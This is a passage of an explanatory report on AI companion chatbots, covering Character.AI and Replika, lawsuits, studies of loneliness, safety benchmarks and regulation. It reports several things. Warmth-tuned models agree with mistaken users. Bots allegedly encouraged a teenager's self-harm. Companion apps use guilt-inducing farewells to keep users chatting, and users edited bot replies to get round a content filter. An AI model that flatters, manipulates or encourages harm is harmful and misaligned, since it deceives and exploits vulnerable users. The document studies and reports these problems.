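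The result is directly relevant to user edits because the training data resembled a log in which people had made each reply kinder without changing the facts. A model trained on such a log might become less truthful even if every edited reply were true. The experiment used conversations with a general assistant, and Ibrahim and colleagues caution that real products may use more sophisticated training. They also note that messages combining personal feelings with factual questions may be rare in practice, though messages about feelings, at least, would be common in a companion app.

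Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's models also kept up their MMLU scores as their replies became more positive, but those scores don't show whether the characters became more likely to agree with a sad user who was wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. It is unclear from Maiya and colleagues' results whether training on a written character description could achieve the same. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, training for the loving character lowered Qwen's score from 54.7% to 47.4%, left Llama's almost unchanged and raised Gemma's slightly. Qwen's score fell almost as far, to 47.9%, when it was trained for a character that tells people hard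 truths and puts human flourishing first.

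## 2023 to 2026: effects on users, disputed edits and new rules

Engineers judge a retrained chatbot against the version it replaces. Someone who has talked to a companion bot every day for a year may think of the old version as a friend or partner, and an update can feel like losing one.

Replika, a companion app that the American company Luka launched in 2017, showed how strong this reaction can be. In February 2023, Luka stopped its bots from taking part in erotic role play, and many users found that bots that had been affectionate the week before now rejected them. In late March, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before 1 February.

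De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users saw the updated bot as a different individual from the one they had known. Users who saw it this way were more likely to mourn the old bot and think less of the new one, and experiments produced similar results. In another of their studies, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

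People may also have been angry about the update because they lost a feature they had paid for. But later complaints about Replika concerned other changes too. *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, analysed 111 Reddit posts by Replika users and 4,401 comments on them. Users reported feeling betrayed or abandoned when an update or a bug changed how their companion behaved. The researchers drew the posts from a larger collection, about half of which was the most popular posts of 2023, so strong reactions are probably over-represented. The study therefore can't show how common such distress was among Replika's millions of users.

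A filter or a new round of tuning can change how a companion bot talks, and users see only that the replies are different. MiniMax had a milder version of this problem when it gave familiar characters a better model. So a company that retrains a companion bot to correct a fault, such as excessive flattery, may hurt the people who were most attached to it.

### The edit button

Character.AI let users rewrite a bot's reply, and the conversation then continued from the new text. This is useful in fiction, since a user can correct a character who has forgotten a name or change the direction of the plot. According to Michigan Public's December 2024 report *Lawsuit*, the app put an "edited" label on replies that users had changed.

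TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* noted that users could also get around the content filter by editing. A user who couldn't get the bot to write something could type it into the bot's reply and let the bot continue from there.

The label means that Character.AI's software recorded which replies users had rewritten, so the company could easily have collected them as training data. There is no public evidence that it did so. The company discloses that it trains models on users' interactions, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. "Interactions" could include edits, but it could equally mean only messages, ratings or ordinary chat logs.

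### Who wrote the harmful replies?

The edit button became important in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the company's bots. She alleged that a character had drawn him into a sexual and emotional relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center also accused the company of harvesting teenagers' data to train its models.

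Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that month that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit, and that the most sexually graphic ones were Setzer's own words. This defence did not cover the exchanges about suicide.

In December 2024, two Texas families filed a second suit. They alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a bot told him that it sympathised with children who kill their parents. They also alleged that a bot had encouraged him to harm himself and "convinced him that his family did not love him". Michigan Public reported that, according to the families' lawyers, none of the chat logs cited in this suit had been edited.

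The company's statement and the lawyers' statement don't contradict each other, because they concern different children. They also leave out a third possibility, that an earlier edit leads the model to write a reply that nobody edits. Suppose a bot would normally write an explicit reply once in 1,000 turns, but does so once in five after the user has rewritten its previous reply to be explicit. The new reply carries no label and the model wrote every word, yet the edit made it 200 times as likely. A court would need the whole conversation, including the original text of any edited replies, to settle who was responsible for such a reply.

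Even a complete log would not settle the legal question. If a child rewrites a reply and the bot continues from it, the company still chose to offer the button to children and to let the bot continue. The company's general position was that users often caused bad replies by trying to provoke them, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. The families argued that the product's design caused the harm, which makes it less important who typed a given sentence.

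### Closing the chats to minors

Character.AI announced changes three days after the families in Texas sued. It had built a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits, especially on romantic content. It also promised parental controls, clearer reminders that the characters weren't real, and a notification after an hour of use. Minors could no longer edit bots' replies, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

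The ban on editing removed one way to get around the filter, and it would make it clearer who had written what in any later dispute about a minor's chats. It did not address replies that the model wrote unprompted. In Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, Dominic Perella, then the company's interim chief executive, said that the company was selling entertainment, so its models had to be fun to talk to, but that it wanted the platform to be both "engaging and safe".

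In October 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, as Fortune (2025) reported. The change took effect in late November. The company explained that regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly. This concern differs from the one behind the edit ban, because a content filter can't stop a teenager from spending every evening with a bot whose replies are all harmless.

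Kentucky's attorney general sued anyway in January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth. In it, the attorney general also objects to a new feature called Stories, in which minors set up scenes between characters. Some of these scenes are allegedly romantic or violent.

### How the cases ended

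Character.AI's main legal defence was that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed but declined to decide whether the output was speech at all. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) disagreed about what should follow:

- Matthew Bergman, who represents the families, argued that a chatbot's text results from statistics and does not express anyone's thoughts.
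- Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that users have a right to receive information, which the government could restrict if chatbot output had no protection.
- Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution pointed out that great literature is often emotionally manipulative too.
- Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, said that even if the output is speech, it may belong to a category that the law doesn't protect.

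No court resolved this in Garcia's case. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, was also a defendant, though it stressed that it was a separate company. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Jones reports that the settlement and dismissal became final in October. The case never went to trial, so no jury examined the edited replies or decided whether the chats contributed to Setzer's death.

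Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

### Loneliness, dependence and long goodbyes

The lawsuits describe a few extreme cases. Researchers have used surveys, usage logs and experiments to study how companion bots affect people in general. Differences in what each study design can show explain the apparent conflicts between their results.

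In the largest recent survey of young people, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026), 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the rest. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too.

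A survey like this doesn't show that the bots made anyone lonely. Suppose lonely people score 7 on a ten-point loneliness scale and everyone else scores 4. If only the lonely people use a companion bot, and it lowers their score to 6, users will still be lonelier than non-users in a survey.

Experiments can separate the two explanations, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion, talk to another person or do something else, such as watching YouTube videos. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person and more than watching videos. In another study, people who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after the conversations. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. A week is too short to show whether people then see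 their friends less.

In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. The nine resulting groups sent over 300,000 messages in total.

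The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with free conversation but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. The voices seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among people who used them heavily.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and this finding attracted the most attention. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is a correlation, like Gallup's. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks was better or worse than not using it.

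OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for signs of emotion in over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore look harmless while a few people became very dependent, and A/B tests that report only average engagement could miss this too.

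The clearest evidence of chatbots talking in a harmful way comes from their replies to goodbyes. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave to farewell messages. Roughly four in ten used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One app, Flourish, never did this, so companion bots can avoid such replies.

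The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells led to up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as neutral ones. Since the researchers assigned the farewells at random, this is good evidence that the wording itself kept people talking. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, which weakens the argument that time spent with a social chatbot measures how much people like it. Manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose users in the long run.

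It is much less clear where the manipulative farewells came from. They could come from a clingy character that a developer wrote into a bot's instructions, from fiction the base model was trained on, or from tuning on engagement. A guilt-inducing reply that delayed a departure would have counted as good under the Chai label that penalised the last replies before a user left. Chai was among the six apps, but the study didn't examine how any company had trained its bots.

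All the research on users has this gap. The studies measure the effects of a whole product, including its characters, its interface and the people it attracts. To isolate the effects of the training method, researchers would have to randomly assign users to one of two versions of the same bot, only one of which was tuned on users' reactions, and track their well-being for months. Chai and Meta ran A/B tests close to this design but reported only engagement.

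### Sixteen platforms tested for safety

Researchers can test what the bots say more easily than how the bots affect people. Wei, Zhang and Tyson, in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2026), put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Talkie. They left out Replika because it gives each user one private companion instead of a catalogue of public characters.

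On each platform, the researchers chose the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random. They asked each character 50 questions from a standard safety test, on subjects such as fraud, toxic language and dangerous information. They asked each question twice in a new chat, joined the two answers, and had a judge model rate the result from 1 to 5. Results rated 3 or higher counted as unsafe. They also asked ten general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the same questions.

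On average, the 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for the general models. Joyland had the highest rate of the platforms, at about 80%, and LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI had the third-lowest. Every general model stayed below 25%.

The gap was especially wide on some subjects. The general models almost never endorsed misconceptions or described groups of people unfairly, but on a typical platform about 60% of the answers to questions that tested for these problems were unsafe. Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the questions designed to elicit it.

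Some of these answers are less alarming than they appear in the figures. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a villain in a story should sound like a villain. The test also used isolated requests, many for things that few people ask a companion. It therefore provides little evidence about the slow effects of a long relationship, and a bot could pass it while telling a lonely user every evening that they need nobody else.

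The test also does not show that tuning caused the difference, because the researchers had no access to the models before tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for role play may have weakened the models' safety training, which would fit the experiments in which harmless data made models refuse less. But the characters' instructions could also explain the difference, and some platforms may have started with less cautious models.

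Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. If users' choices lead them to less safe characters, a company that trains on its most popular chats would collect more unsafe replies than one that samples characters evenly. A cap on each character's share of the data, like Meta's, would reduce this effect.

### Private chats as an asset

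People tell companion bots things they would tell few others. The Replika users in Henriksen and colleagues' study had shared details of their personal lives, mental health and sexual preferences. Some bots encourage this by promising privacy they can't guarantee. Character.AI's chatbot told users who asked whether their conversations were private that it would share nothing without their permission, according to a US Justice Department filing quoted by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that it seemed to allow the sale of at least some chat histories.

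During the bankruptcy, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction, which covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Under the terms proposed at the time, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked.

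Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction of Character.AI's platform, including its models, in December 2026 with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied selling user data to a data buyer. It said that chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters, but that the accounts and data of under-18s would not. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

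Leaving out minors' accounts solves only part of the problem. Children who gave a false age would count as adults, and if the company trained on minors' chats, the models it is selling may retain something from those chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built the models. The court may be able to find this out, because the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

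The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has imposed a stricter remedy before. In 2022, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy data collected from children under 13 and any models built with it. It imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo app that had used people's faces. Destroying a companion app's model would also change every character at once, as Replika's update did, even for adults whose data the company was entitled to use.

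### What the rules require

Regulators have approached companion bots mainly through privacy and child protection. Few rules deal directly with training on users' reactions.

Italy's data protection authority acted first, ordering Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and the lack of any age check. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million after finding that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and had failed to check ages. European privacy law requires a legal basis for each purpose, so a basis for running a chat does not automatically cover training on it. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model, what personal data it had used and whether it had anonymized the data.

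In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion products affect children. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm, and how they use personal information from conversations. The orders don't forbid any practice.

California's law SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. They must tell people that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For users they know to be minors, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, which encourage compulsive use, but legislators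 dropped that clause.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users at risk of suicide and a reminder to users of any age, at the start and at least every three hours, that the companion is not human. China's internet regulator addressed training more directly in December 2025, with draft rules that would require providers to get separate consent to train on what users say to humanlike bots.

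| Measure | On engagement | On training with private chats |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's decisions on Replika | No specific limit | Needs a legal basis; separate inquiry into training |
| FTC inquiry | Companies must explain how they profit from it | Companies must explain how they use personal data |
| California's SB 243 | Break reminders for known minors | No specific rule |
| New York's law | Reminders that the bot isn't human | No specific rule |
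| China's draft rules | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | Separate consent from the user |

Under the two American state laws, a company could show every reminder on time and still train its bot on adults' chats to keep them talking, although general privacy and consumer law might prevent this. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems. People could then sue over a chatbot's design as they can over a faulty machine, and a court might have to decide whether tuning a companion chatbot for engagement makes it defective.
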